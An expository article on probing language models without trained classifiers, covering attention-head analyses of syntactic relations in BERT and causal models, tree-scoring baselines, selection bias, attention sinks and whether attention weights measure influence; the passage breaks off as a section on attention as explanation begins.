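# Probing language models without trained classifiers: attention weights and perturbation-based impact matrices

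## Why probe without a classifier, and the background needed

Probing a language model means examining it to find out what structure it has learned. Classifier-free methods do this without training a second model to extract the structure. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words from other words. The text has no grammatical annotation, but researchers regularly find something like grammar in the trained network, such as information about which noun is the subject of which verb. A classifier-free probe uses a table of scores, one for each pair of words in a sentence, and compares the structure in that table with one that linguists have already worked out. The scores come either from attention weights, which the network computes as it processes a sentence, or from how its predictions change when a researcher hides some of the words. Some researchers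 have applied the same idea to protein models, with amino acids in place of words.

Most early probing work used classifiers. A researcher runs annotated sentences through the model, records the vector of numbers that the model computes for each word, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech, from that vector. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the vectors contain information about that property. But Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the measured accuracy depends on the classifier and its annotated training data as well as on the model.

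Suppose the vectors record only which word stands at each position, and no grammar. A classifier with enough annotated examples can still learn that *the* is a determiner and *flight* a noun, and then tag most new text correctly. All the grammar is in the classifier, which learned it from the annotations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that as long as the vectors lose no information about the sentence, a flexible enough classifier can learn any task from them, given enough annotated examples. Their own probes had up to 39,832 annotated sentences to learn from. Several groups trained classifiers on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and Belinkov reports that the classifiers still recovered a significant amount of information.

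Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Some keep the classifier simple, usually linear, so that it can't learn much on its own. Hewitt and Liang added control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors hold. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) ask how far one is still relying on the original model if a more complex probe recovers more. The two sides partly want to measure different things. A powerful probe is reasonable for testing whether the information is there in any form, but poor for testing whether the model has already organised its information grammatically, which is usually what people want to know.

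One response to this uncertainty about the probe is to drop the classifier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this reason for doing so in *Perturbed Masking*. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) gives the same reason for the whole family of methods, which it calls "parameter-free" because the probe has no trained parameters of its own.

### The three steps

Most of the methods in this family follow a scheme that Belinkov sets out briefly:

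1. Compute a score for every pair of words in the sentence.
2. Feed the scores to a general-purpose algorithm that turns them into a single structure, usually a tree.
3. Compare that structure with a reference, usually a tree that human annotators drew or corrected.

Annotated trees are used only in the third step, so a good match can't result from training a probe on them. This removes the ambiguity described above, but others remain. The algorithm in the second step has built-in assumptions, and Belinkov suggests that its complexity might fairly count against the method. It also returns a tree for any table, even one of random numbers. The existence of a tree is therefore not evidence, and the argument depends entirely on the comparison with annotated trees.

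(Some classifier-free methods don't use word pairs at all. DirectProbe, which *Towards Transparent AI* describes, takes labelled examples and studies the geometry of their vectors, to approximate the set of all classifiers that would fit them. The methods that follow here are the pairwise ones.)

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare word may become three or four tokens, so making a table with one row and column per word requires merging the rows and columns of tokens from the same word. The model turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from the others. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state of *flight* depends on the surrounding sentence as well as the word itself.

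In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this exchange between tokens happens in attention heads. Each layer has several. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

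where d is the length of a query or key vector. In words: to update token i, take the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, which gives one number per token. Divide by √d, which keeps the numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then raises e to each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights, and the head's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors in those proportions.

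For a sentence of n tokens, softmax(QKᵀ / √d) is an n-by-n table in which row i holds the shares of attention that token i gives to each token. The model already computes this table of scores for token pairs, which explains much of its appeal as a probe. However, the shares may not measure influence, because the layer then combines the outputs of all its heads, transforms them further and adds back the hidden state it started from.

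### Masked and causal models

Language models differ in which words they can use to make a prediction. A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. During training, as Wu and colleagues describe it, BERT predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in each passage. Of these, 80% are replaced with a special mask symbol, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. Because BERT is trained on masked text, a researcher can mask one or two words and see how the predictions change while keeping the input fairly close to what the model saw in training.

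Most current chatbots are causal language models, which predict each token only from the tokens before it. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so half the attention table is zero by construction, and hiding a later token has no effect on the model's prediction of an earlier one. A masked model, by contrast, gives every pair of tokens a score in each direction.

### Two kinds of tree

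Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. The draft textbook chapter *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows both for the sentence *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*.

A dependency tree links words directly to each other. One word is the root, and every other word attaches to exactly one governing word. In *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*, the root is *prefer*. *I* and *flight* attach to *prefer*; *the*, *morning* and *Denver* attach to *flight*; and *through* attaches to *Denver*. Attaching *through* to *Denver* may look odd, but it follows a convention of Universal Dependencies, a project covering more than 100 languages. Its *Syntax* guidelines attach function words, such as articles and prepositions, to the content words they go with. According to the guidelines, many versions of dependency grammar instead attach the content word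 to the function word.

A constituency tree groups words into phrases inside larger phrases, which one can write with brackets:

[I [prefer [the [[morning flight] [through Denver]]]]]

A treebank is a collection of sentences with such trees. The Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* sentences are the usual test for English, has constituency trees, which software can convert into dependency trees.

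### Scoring a tree, and what a trivial tree scores

The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that a tree attaches to the correct governing word. Someone who knows no English could build a tree by attaching each word to the next one. The table compares this chain, and the reverse chain that attaches each word to the previous one, with the reference tree.

| Word | Governing word in the reference | Next-word chain | Previous-word chain |
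|---|---|---|---|
| I | prefer | prefer ✓ | (root) |
| prefer | (root) | the | I |
| the | flight | morning | prefer |
| morning | flight | flight ✓ | the |
| flight | prefer | through | morning |
| through | Denver | Denver ✓ | flight |
| Denver | flight | (root) | through |

If the root counts as an attachment, as it does in Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, the next-word chain gets 3 of 7 right (43%) and the previous-word chain gets none. Some researchers give every method the correct root in advance. The next-word chain would then also get *prefer* right, for a score of 4 of 7.

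The undirected version (UUAS) ignores which end of a link governs the other. A tree over n words has n − 1 links, here six, and both chains have the same six. Three of them (*I–prefer*, *morning–flight*, *through–Denver*) are in the reference, so each chain scores 50%. For a chain, UUAS is the proportion of reference links that join neighbouring words. The score also depends on the annotators' conventions. If prepositions governed their nouns, the reference would link *flight* to *through* and *through* to *Denver*, and the same chains would score 4 of 6.

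For constituency trees, the measure is bracket F1. Precision (P) is the share of proposed brackets that are in the reference, recall (R) is the share of reference brackets that are in the proposal, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give a version that also checks the type of phrase. Unsupervised work ignores the type. It also drops punctuation, single words and the bracket around the whole sentence, since every tree would get those right (*Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings*, 2021). It usually computes F1 for each sentence and then averages the scores (*Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, 2020).

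Here the trivial tree is the right-branching one, which splits off one word at a time from the left: [I [prefer [the [morning [flight [through Denver]]]]]]. This tree and the reference each have five brackets that count, and four of them match, so F1 is 80%. The fifth bracket groups *flight through Denver*, where the reference groups *morning flight*. The left-branching tree, which splits off words from the right, scores 0.

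The pattern in that one sentence also holds over whole treebanks. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) found in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* that linking adjacent words in *Wall Street Journal* sentences gives a UUAS of 0.49, against 0.22 for trees from random tables. On the English part of a parallel treebank, Wu and colleagues measured a UAS of 35.0% for the next-word chain and 10.7% for the previous-word chain, with the correct root supplied. *Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings* gives bracketing scores on the Penn Treebank of 39.5 for right-branching trees, 19.2 for random ones and 8.7 for left-branching ones.

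English word order accounts for this. Articles, adjectives, auxiliaries and prepositions come before the word they go with, often immediately before, and under the Universal Dependencies rule they attach to it, so "attach to the next word" is often right. Verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, so phrases tend to start with a short word and have most of their material to its right. Japanese shows the opposite pattern. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) lists scores of 29.4 for left-branching trees and 9.8 for right-branching ones.

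So a raw score means very little without its baseline. Hoover and colleagues also extracted trees from BERT's predictions, and these scored 0.46 to 0.47, twice the random figure but slightly worse than linking neighbours. Comparisons between languages can mislead even more. With a multilingual BERT, the same team got a higher score for Korean (0.49) than for German (0.46), but only the German score beat linking neighbours, which gives 0.58 in Korean and 0.42 in German. Baselines also vary with sentence length. Wu and colleagues' next-word chain rises to 49.5% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of about ten words or fewer.

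The maximum score also needs adjusting, at least for brackets, because most tree extraction algorithms split every phrase in two, while Penn Treebank phrases are often flat. If the annotators had left *the morning flight* as a single three-word phrase, the reference would have four brackets and any binary tree would still have five, so the best possible F1 would be 89%. Over the whole test set, the best possible F1 is 84.3%.

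It is debatable how much failing to beat a trivial baseline should count against a method. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) stresses that the right-branching baseline "encodes a significant fact about English structure", and that a system for inducing grammar "need not beat it to claim a degree of success". That's partly fair, because choosing right-branching over left-branching trees takes some knowledge of English, and a method that arrived at the same preference unaided would have found something real. But a method that only matches the baseline may have found only word order, and the total score can't distinguish the two cases.

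### Which models the evidence covers

Nearly everything above concerns BERT and English, as does most of the wider literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what transformer language models learn about syntax, by any method. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results collected, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the studies, 59% looked only at models that use context on both sides, 28% looked only at causal models, and 13% compared the two, although causal models have dominated more recent work. English was the only language in 69% of the articles. For pairwise probes, the skew towards BERT is partly practical, because the perturbation methods grew out of BERT's training task, and a causal model has no direct equivalent of masking a word and predicting it from both sides.

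## Reading word relations from single attention heads

The simplest classifier-free probe uses the attention weights of a single head to predict grammatical relations. For each word in a sentence, the researcher takes the other word to which the head gives the most weight as the predicted grammatical partner, then checks the prediction against a treebank. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, did this for every head in the base-sized English BERT, which has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers). They name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, so 8-10 is head 10 of layer 8.

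### From token weights to a predicted partner

BERT splits about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data into pieces. To convert token-to-token attention into word-to-word attention, they sum the weights going to a split word's pieces and average the weights coming from them. The sum gives the total attention to the word, which is divided among its pieces. Each piece's outgoing weights already sum to 1, so averaging them ensures that the word's outgoing weights also sum to 1.

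Suppose BERT splits *untangled* into *untang* and *led* in the sentence *She untangled the kite*, and one head produces the weights below. The numbers are invented and exclude the markers BERT adds at the start and end of the sentence. Each row shows how one token divides its attention.

| | She | untang | led | the | kite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| untang | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
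| led | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| kite | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Merging the two pieces of the verb gives a word table:

| | She | untangled | the | kite | Most-attended other word | Governing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | kite | untangled |
| untangled | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.40 | kite | (root) |
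| the | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 | kite | kite ✓ |
| kite | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | untangled | untangled ✓ |

The row for *kite* shows why merging has to come first. Its largest single weight is 0.35, on *the*, but the verb's two pieces together get 0.55.

This head is right about the determiner and the direct object but wrong about the subject. Clark and colleagues also score each head in the opposite direction, checking whether the governing word picks its dependent. In that direction, *untangled* correctly picks its object but can't also pick its subject, because each word gets only one prediction. For every relation but one in their results, the best head is one where dependents attend to governing words. They suggest that the one-prediction limit explains this, since a governing word may have several dependents but a dependent has exactly one governing word. The exception is the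 object of a preposition, where the limit hardly matters because a preposition usually has just one object.

A head's score for a relation is the share of that relation's instances in the whole treebank for which the head's prediction is correct. With 144 heads and two directions, each relation gets 288 scores, and the researchers report the highest.

Such a score measures only recall. The score for direct objects covers only the words that annotators marked as direct objects, so it doesn't measure what the head does with other words. A high score therefore doesn't mean that one could use the head to find direct objects in an unannotated sentence. In head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, a marker that BERT puts after each passage of text. Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the separator is how the head does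 nothing when its relation is absent. But they ignore the markers when they look for the most-attended word (which makes little difference to most heads' accuracy), so the rule draws a link from every word, including those that mostly attend to the separator.

### Specialist heads in BERT

The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, converted to Stanford Dependencies, which predates Universal Dependencies and treats prepositions as governing their nouns. For comparison, Clark and colleagues built a simple baseline for each relation that always guesses the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the word two places back. They chose the distance that worked best for that relation.

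| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner (*the* → *kite*) | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary (*was* → *seen*) | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
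| Preposition to the word it modifies | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Comparing the heads with simple baselines changes their ranking a good deal. The highest accuracy Clark and colleagues list is 99.1%, for verb particles (the *up* in *gave up*), but always guessing the previous word gets 91.4%. For nouns modifying nouns, the best head is barely more accurate than always guessing the next word. The direct-object head improves on its baseline much more, picking the right verb more than twice as often. No fixed distance works well for this relation because a verb and its object often have an article or an adjective between them, and sometimes several words.

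No single head does well on all relations. The best one scores 34.5% overall, only about 8 percentage points better than always guessing the next word. Most heads that do well on any relation do so on just one or a few, and researchers call these specialist heads.

Some of the errors are disagreements about annotation. For possessives such as *the company's profit*, head 7-6 links *'s* to the noun, while the treebank links *company* to it. Clark and colleagues counted the head's version as correct. That seems reasonable, but it means they changed the scoring for one relation after seeing the head's output.

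*What Does BERT Look At?* also tests whether any head tracks coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as *the senator* and *she* might. These links tend to be longer than grammatical ones. The test, on the standard annotated dataset CoNLL-2012, measures how often the main word of an expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier expression was correct 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was correct 52% of the time. A hand-written system that checks wording first and then number, gender and person reached 69%. The head came close to that system, but the documents were cut to 128 tokens, which removed the longest links.

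### One head, one whole sentence

A model with no parser in it might still have specialist heads, so a further question is whether any single head encodes the full tree. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on two larger models, BERT-large and RoBERTa, each with 384 heads (24 layers of 16). RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained more, and on more text. The reference trees came from the English part of a parallel treebank annotated with Universal Dependencies.

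They extracted links in two ways. The maximum-weight method is essentially the one above, except that a link counts as correct whichever of its two words attends to the other. Its links need not form a tree, because two words can attend most to each other and parts of the sentence can stay unconnected. The maximum spanning tree method finds the tree over the whole sentence whose links have the greatest total weight, starting from the correct root, which the researchers supply.

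With the maximum-weight method, the best head for each relation scored as follows. The last column comes from a BERT-large with random weights.

| Relation | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa (%) | Fixed distance (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Preposition and its noun | 88.8 | 75.6 | 38.7 | 13.7 |
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
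| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 44.4 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

As with BERT-base, the margins are large for objects and determiners and small for adjectives and adverbs. RoBERTa scores lower in every row, even though it does better than BERT on most language tasks. When Htut and colleagues took the links from spanning trees instead, RoBERTa scored higher than the BERT models on the four relations they compared. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how the links are extracted.

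The results for whole trees were disappointing. In most layers, the best head's spanning tree beat a right-branching tree, but not by much, even though only the spanning trees were given the correct root. Htut and colleagues conclude that BERT has specialists but no generalist, meaning no head that parses whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

Information about word relations is apparently spread over many of BERT's attention heads, so testing heads one at a time can miss it. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to weigh all 144 heads of BERT-base together, and it reached an unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of 61. The score rose to 77 when the weighting could also depend on the two words. A classifier given only the words and their distance scored 58. Later work has tried to combine the attention weights from many heads into trees without training.

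Htut and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning BERT-large changes these results. They used one model fine-tuned on CoLA, a dataset of judgements about whether sentences are grammatical, and one fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning on CoLA made little difference, even though the task is about grammar. Fine-tuning on MNLI slightly lowered accuracy on most short-range relations but raised it on links between clauses, from 26.6% to 34.5% for adverbial clauses and from 48.1% to 63.0% for clauses used as subjects. Every score for clauses used as subjects is a multiple of 1/27, so the treebank probably contains only 27 examples, and the gain would come from four of them.

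### Choosing the winner

These experiments involve no training, but they use annotations to choose the heads as well as to evaluate them. Identifying 8-10 as the direct-object head requires scoring all the heads on annotated direct objects and keeping the best. This amounts to fitting one parameter for each relation, with 288 possible values in Clark and colleagues' case. That is far less freedom than a classifier has, but enough that a head can score best by chance.

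How much it matters depends on the number of examples. Take a relation that occurs 27 times, in sentences of 21 words, and suppose that each head simply picks another word at random. On average a head is right 5% of the time. But the best of 384 such heads has about an even chance of being right six or more times, for a score of at least 22%. If the relation occurs 1,000 times, the best of the 384 will score only about 7%. In Htut and colleagues' results, the random-weight model does best on clauses used as subjects, at exactly 6 out of 27. (The close match is partly luck, because counting links in either direction raises the odds.)

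So chance can't explain the score of 86% or more for objects. For common relations, word order is a bigger worry than chance. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT-base that put over half their attention on the previous token, and five that do the same for the next token. If a relation usually joins adjacent words, a search over all the heads will find one of these, and it will appear to specialise in that relation. Comparing with a randomly weighted model doesn't rule this out. Random BERT gets 12.6% on determiners, while always choosing the word at a fixed distance gets 56.7%, so random BERT evidently has no head that consistently picks out a neighbour. The two baselines rule out different explanations. Clark and colleagues applied only the fixed-distance baseline to single heads, though they used random weights as a control for their trained classifier, whose score fell from 77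 to 30.

The usual way to avoid selection bias is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its score on another, but neither paper describes doing this. Replication provides much the same check for the strongest results. The best direct-object head scores 86.8% in BERT-base on newspaper text, and the best object head scores 86.4% in BERT-large on a different treebank with a different annotation scheme. The small margins lack this support. A lead of 0.2 points for nouns modifying nouns, found by searching 288 candidates, is not evidence that the head specializes in that relation.

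Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, object more generally that studies of head roles often report averages over sentences without testing for statistical significance, and use scores that can't be compared across studies. They propose a single score for all kinds of role, including grammatical and positional ones, and a hypothesis test to decide whether a head has a given role. Their method also allows a head to have several roles, which is often hard to see from a list of the best head for each role.

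### Causal models since 2025

All these results date from 2019 and concern masked models. The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) treats the existence of heads specialised in grammatical relations as amply demonstrated, but four of the five papers it cites for this are from 2018 and 2019.

The method has to be adjusted for causal models, where each pair of words has only one attention weight, from the later word to the earlier one. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, therefore take the strongest link in either direction for each word. This favours some links over others, because attention from an early word is spread over fewer tokens than attention from a later one, but they got similar results when they tried correcting for it. They then pick the best attention head for each relation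 and average the accuracies, weighted by how common the relations are. They call this average UAS, but it isn't the score of any tree, because choosing which attention head to use for a word requires already knowing the word's relation.

Their models were small. The GPT-2-style ones had one or two layers, and those from Pythia, a family of open models with saved training checkpoints, had up to 410 million parameters. In both families this score rose suddenly early in training, and performance on BLiMP, a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, jumped soon after. When they penalised attention between grammatically linked words during training, a two-layer model ended up with almost no such heads and a lower BLiMP score.

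Aoyama and Wilcox also corrected for many comparisons. They switched off heads one at a time to see how this changed the models' fit to human reading times, then computed 200 correlations between that change and how specialised a head was. Some of the correlations for grammatical heads were significant at the usual 0.05 level, but about ten of 200 tests should reach that level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here, and none of the correlations for grammatical heads met this stricter threshold.

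Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, offer a stricter control than random weights. They trained GPT-2 Small models from scratch on English Wikipedia and on altered versions of it. In the models trained on normal English, attention to function words such as articles and prepositions was concentrated in a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, across three random starting points. When they kept the positions of the function words but shuffled which word went where, the attention spread over many more heads. Both kinds of model are fully trained transformers, so the architecture alone can't explain the concentration.

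For larger models, researchers now mostly start with one task, alter the output of each head to see which ones change the model's answer, and only then look at where those heads attend. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B, using 300 pairs of constructed sentence openings such as *When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at*. Head 6 in layer 13 behaves much like Clark and colleagues' coreference head: *he* attends to *John*, and *her* to *Mary*. When the researchers added *them* at the end, *them* attended to the whole phrase *Mary and her sister*, most strongly to *sister* and *and*. They found a similar set of heads in GPT2-medium. Coreference heads therefore aren't unique to BERT, but these findings come from a few sentence templates, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the 65%.

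Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose between *is* and *are* after phrases like *the keys to the cabinet*. They chose the heads on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 192 others, a separation the 2019 work lacked. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia gets agreement right within the first 2% of training, when two heads carry most of the information about the subject's number. By the end of training, a single different head carries most of it, with hardly any change in accuracy. A list of specialist heads may therefore be accurate for only one checkpoint.

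Their design also exposes a problem with scoring causal models against a treebank. The model needs the subject's number before it produces the verb, so the relevant link runs from *cabinet*, the last word it has received as input, to *keys*. A treebank has no link between those two words, so the most-attended-word method would mark the head wrong. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, allow for this by treating a word as two positions, one where the model predicts it and one where the model receives it as input. They examined four translation-capable models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found heads that attend to links such as that between a pronoun and its antecedent, including some that help with several relations. They also found heads that attend strongly to a relation even though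 forcing more attention onto it does not improve accuracy. This is one of several reasons to doubt that attention weights measure influence.

How much a model relies on single heads varies with the model and the task. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports experiments that copied the output of single heads from one translation run into another. One head in Llama 3 8B and one in Aya Expanse strongly affected which sentence structure the model used, while in mGPT the effect was spread over several heads. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) finds that removing a small set of heads makes most models much less accurate at tracking which pronoun belongs to whom, but Llama-3.1-8B loses no more accuracy than when random heads are removed. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) finds that several heads contribute to each grammatical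 transformation of a sentence and none is indispensable. The parts of each layer that process tokens separately contribute more than attention does, and an attention table can't show what they do.

None of these 2026 experiments repeats the full 2019 survey, which scored every head on every relation in a treebank. Some evidence on how relations differ in larger causal models comes from trained probes. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to the hidden states of five models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and scored each relation separately. Accuracy varied widely between relations. It fell as the words got further apart, and it was lower for relations whose governing words are more varied in meaning. The paper conjectures that attention heads are the reason, because if a head works by pointing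 from a dependent to its governing word, it will have more trouble when the possible targets have little in common.

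## Whether attention weights measure influence

Scoring heads by their most-attended word assumes that a large weight marks an important link. This assumption fails for BERT's separator token, which gets a great deal of attention. Clark and colleagues found that changing the weights on this token hardly affected BERT's predictions.

### What the weight multiplies

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a token contributes to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token i as

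yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW + b)O

Here xⱼ is the hidden state of token j and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. W and b turn the hidden state into a value vector, and the matrix O maps that vector to the dimension of a hidden state. Token j therefore contributes the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the length of this vector, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight.

Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.9 and *kite* a weight of 0.1, and the vectors have just two numbers each:

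| Token | Weight α | f(x) | α f(x) | Length of α f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| *kite* | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

*Kite* has a ninth of the separator's weight but contributes more than five times as much. Even that contribution may have little effect on the model, because the residual connection adds the layer's input back to the attention output. If the token's hidden state was (6, 8), which has length 10, this head changes it to (6.39, 8.4) by adding a vector of length 0.56.

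Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT-base when they compared α with the length of f(x) on 992 Wikipedia passages. The rank correlation was −0.69 for separators, so heads that give the separator more weight tend to give it a shorter vector, and the two largely cancel out. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary tokens (−0.06).

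The correction is probably modest for grammatical links between ordinary words. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) is 22% of its mean, so a word with twice the weight of the next highest will usually still rank first. But common words tend to have shorter vectors (the correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length is 0.75), so using lengths would systematically lower the scores of words like *the* and *of*.

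Kobayashi and colleagues tested the accuracy of their measure on translation rather than grammar. They trained German-to-English models and used attention to match each English word to a German one. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. An established alignment program, fast_align, gets 28.4%. The layer with the longest weighted vectors on average was also the most accurate, so one could have picked it without annotated examples.

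The length of a contribution is still an imperfect measure of its effect. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out, and the formula does not include what later layers do with the result.

### Attention sinks

In causal models, the first token usually plays the separator's part. A token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average:

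| Model | Heads | Share with a strong first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

The first token in these models is normally a marker for the beginning of the text, but which token it is hardly matters to the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position and looked for the extreme internal values that usually accompany a sink. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the tokens produced these values in first position, but few did in later positions. The first token in a causal model can attend only to itself, so each layer's attention changes it in a fixed way whatever the text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, also trace the sink to the structure of causal attention.

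Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a low weight. One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink can still keep a head's effect small. Barbero and colleagues found that this head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. The marker's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

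A sink still affects the model by reducing the weight left for everything else. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place, then removed it. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks stop a deep model from averaging its tokens together until they become indistinguishable. When they changed *greatest* to *best* in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the hidden states if the marker was missing.

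Sun and colleagues describe sinks as a makeshift gate, and they tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with a real gate, which scales attention output according to the current hidden state. With a separate gate for each channel of the output, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity (another measure of prediction error) barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. Gates that couldn't respond to the hidden state left most of the sinks in place. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks also disappeared in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. So a model can do without sinks if it has another way to switch heads off, but sinks can't simply be removed from a model that learned to rely on them.

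The two teams disagree about how text length affects sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on 128-token passages, and more as the passages got longer. Sun and colleagues found that the maximum length made little difference (42.1% of heads at 256 tokens, 46.0% at 4,096), but that sinks became rare, at 1.2%, when they trained a model only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant words when nearby ones are enough. In both explanations heads ignore most of the text, and the models differed greatly in size, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

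It also isn't settled whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences the output.

If a probe keeps the sink's column in the attention table, it can attach most of the sentence to one token. Barbero and colleagues found that when the model has no beginning marker, the sink forms on whatever token comes first, which makes the problem worse because that token may be a real word. If the probe removes the column, rescaling the remaining weights can make a nearly inactive head appear to clearly favor one word. For example, if a head gives the marker 0.97 and two words 0.02 and 0.01, the words' weights become 0.67 and 0.33.

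### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have separately studied whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, starting with text classifiers older than BERT. In these classifiers, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and the classifier predicts from that average.

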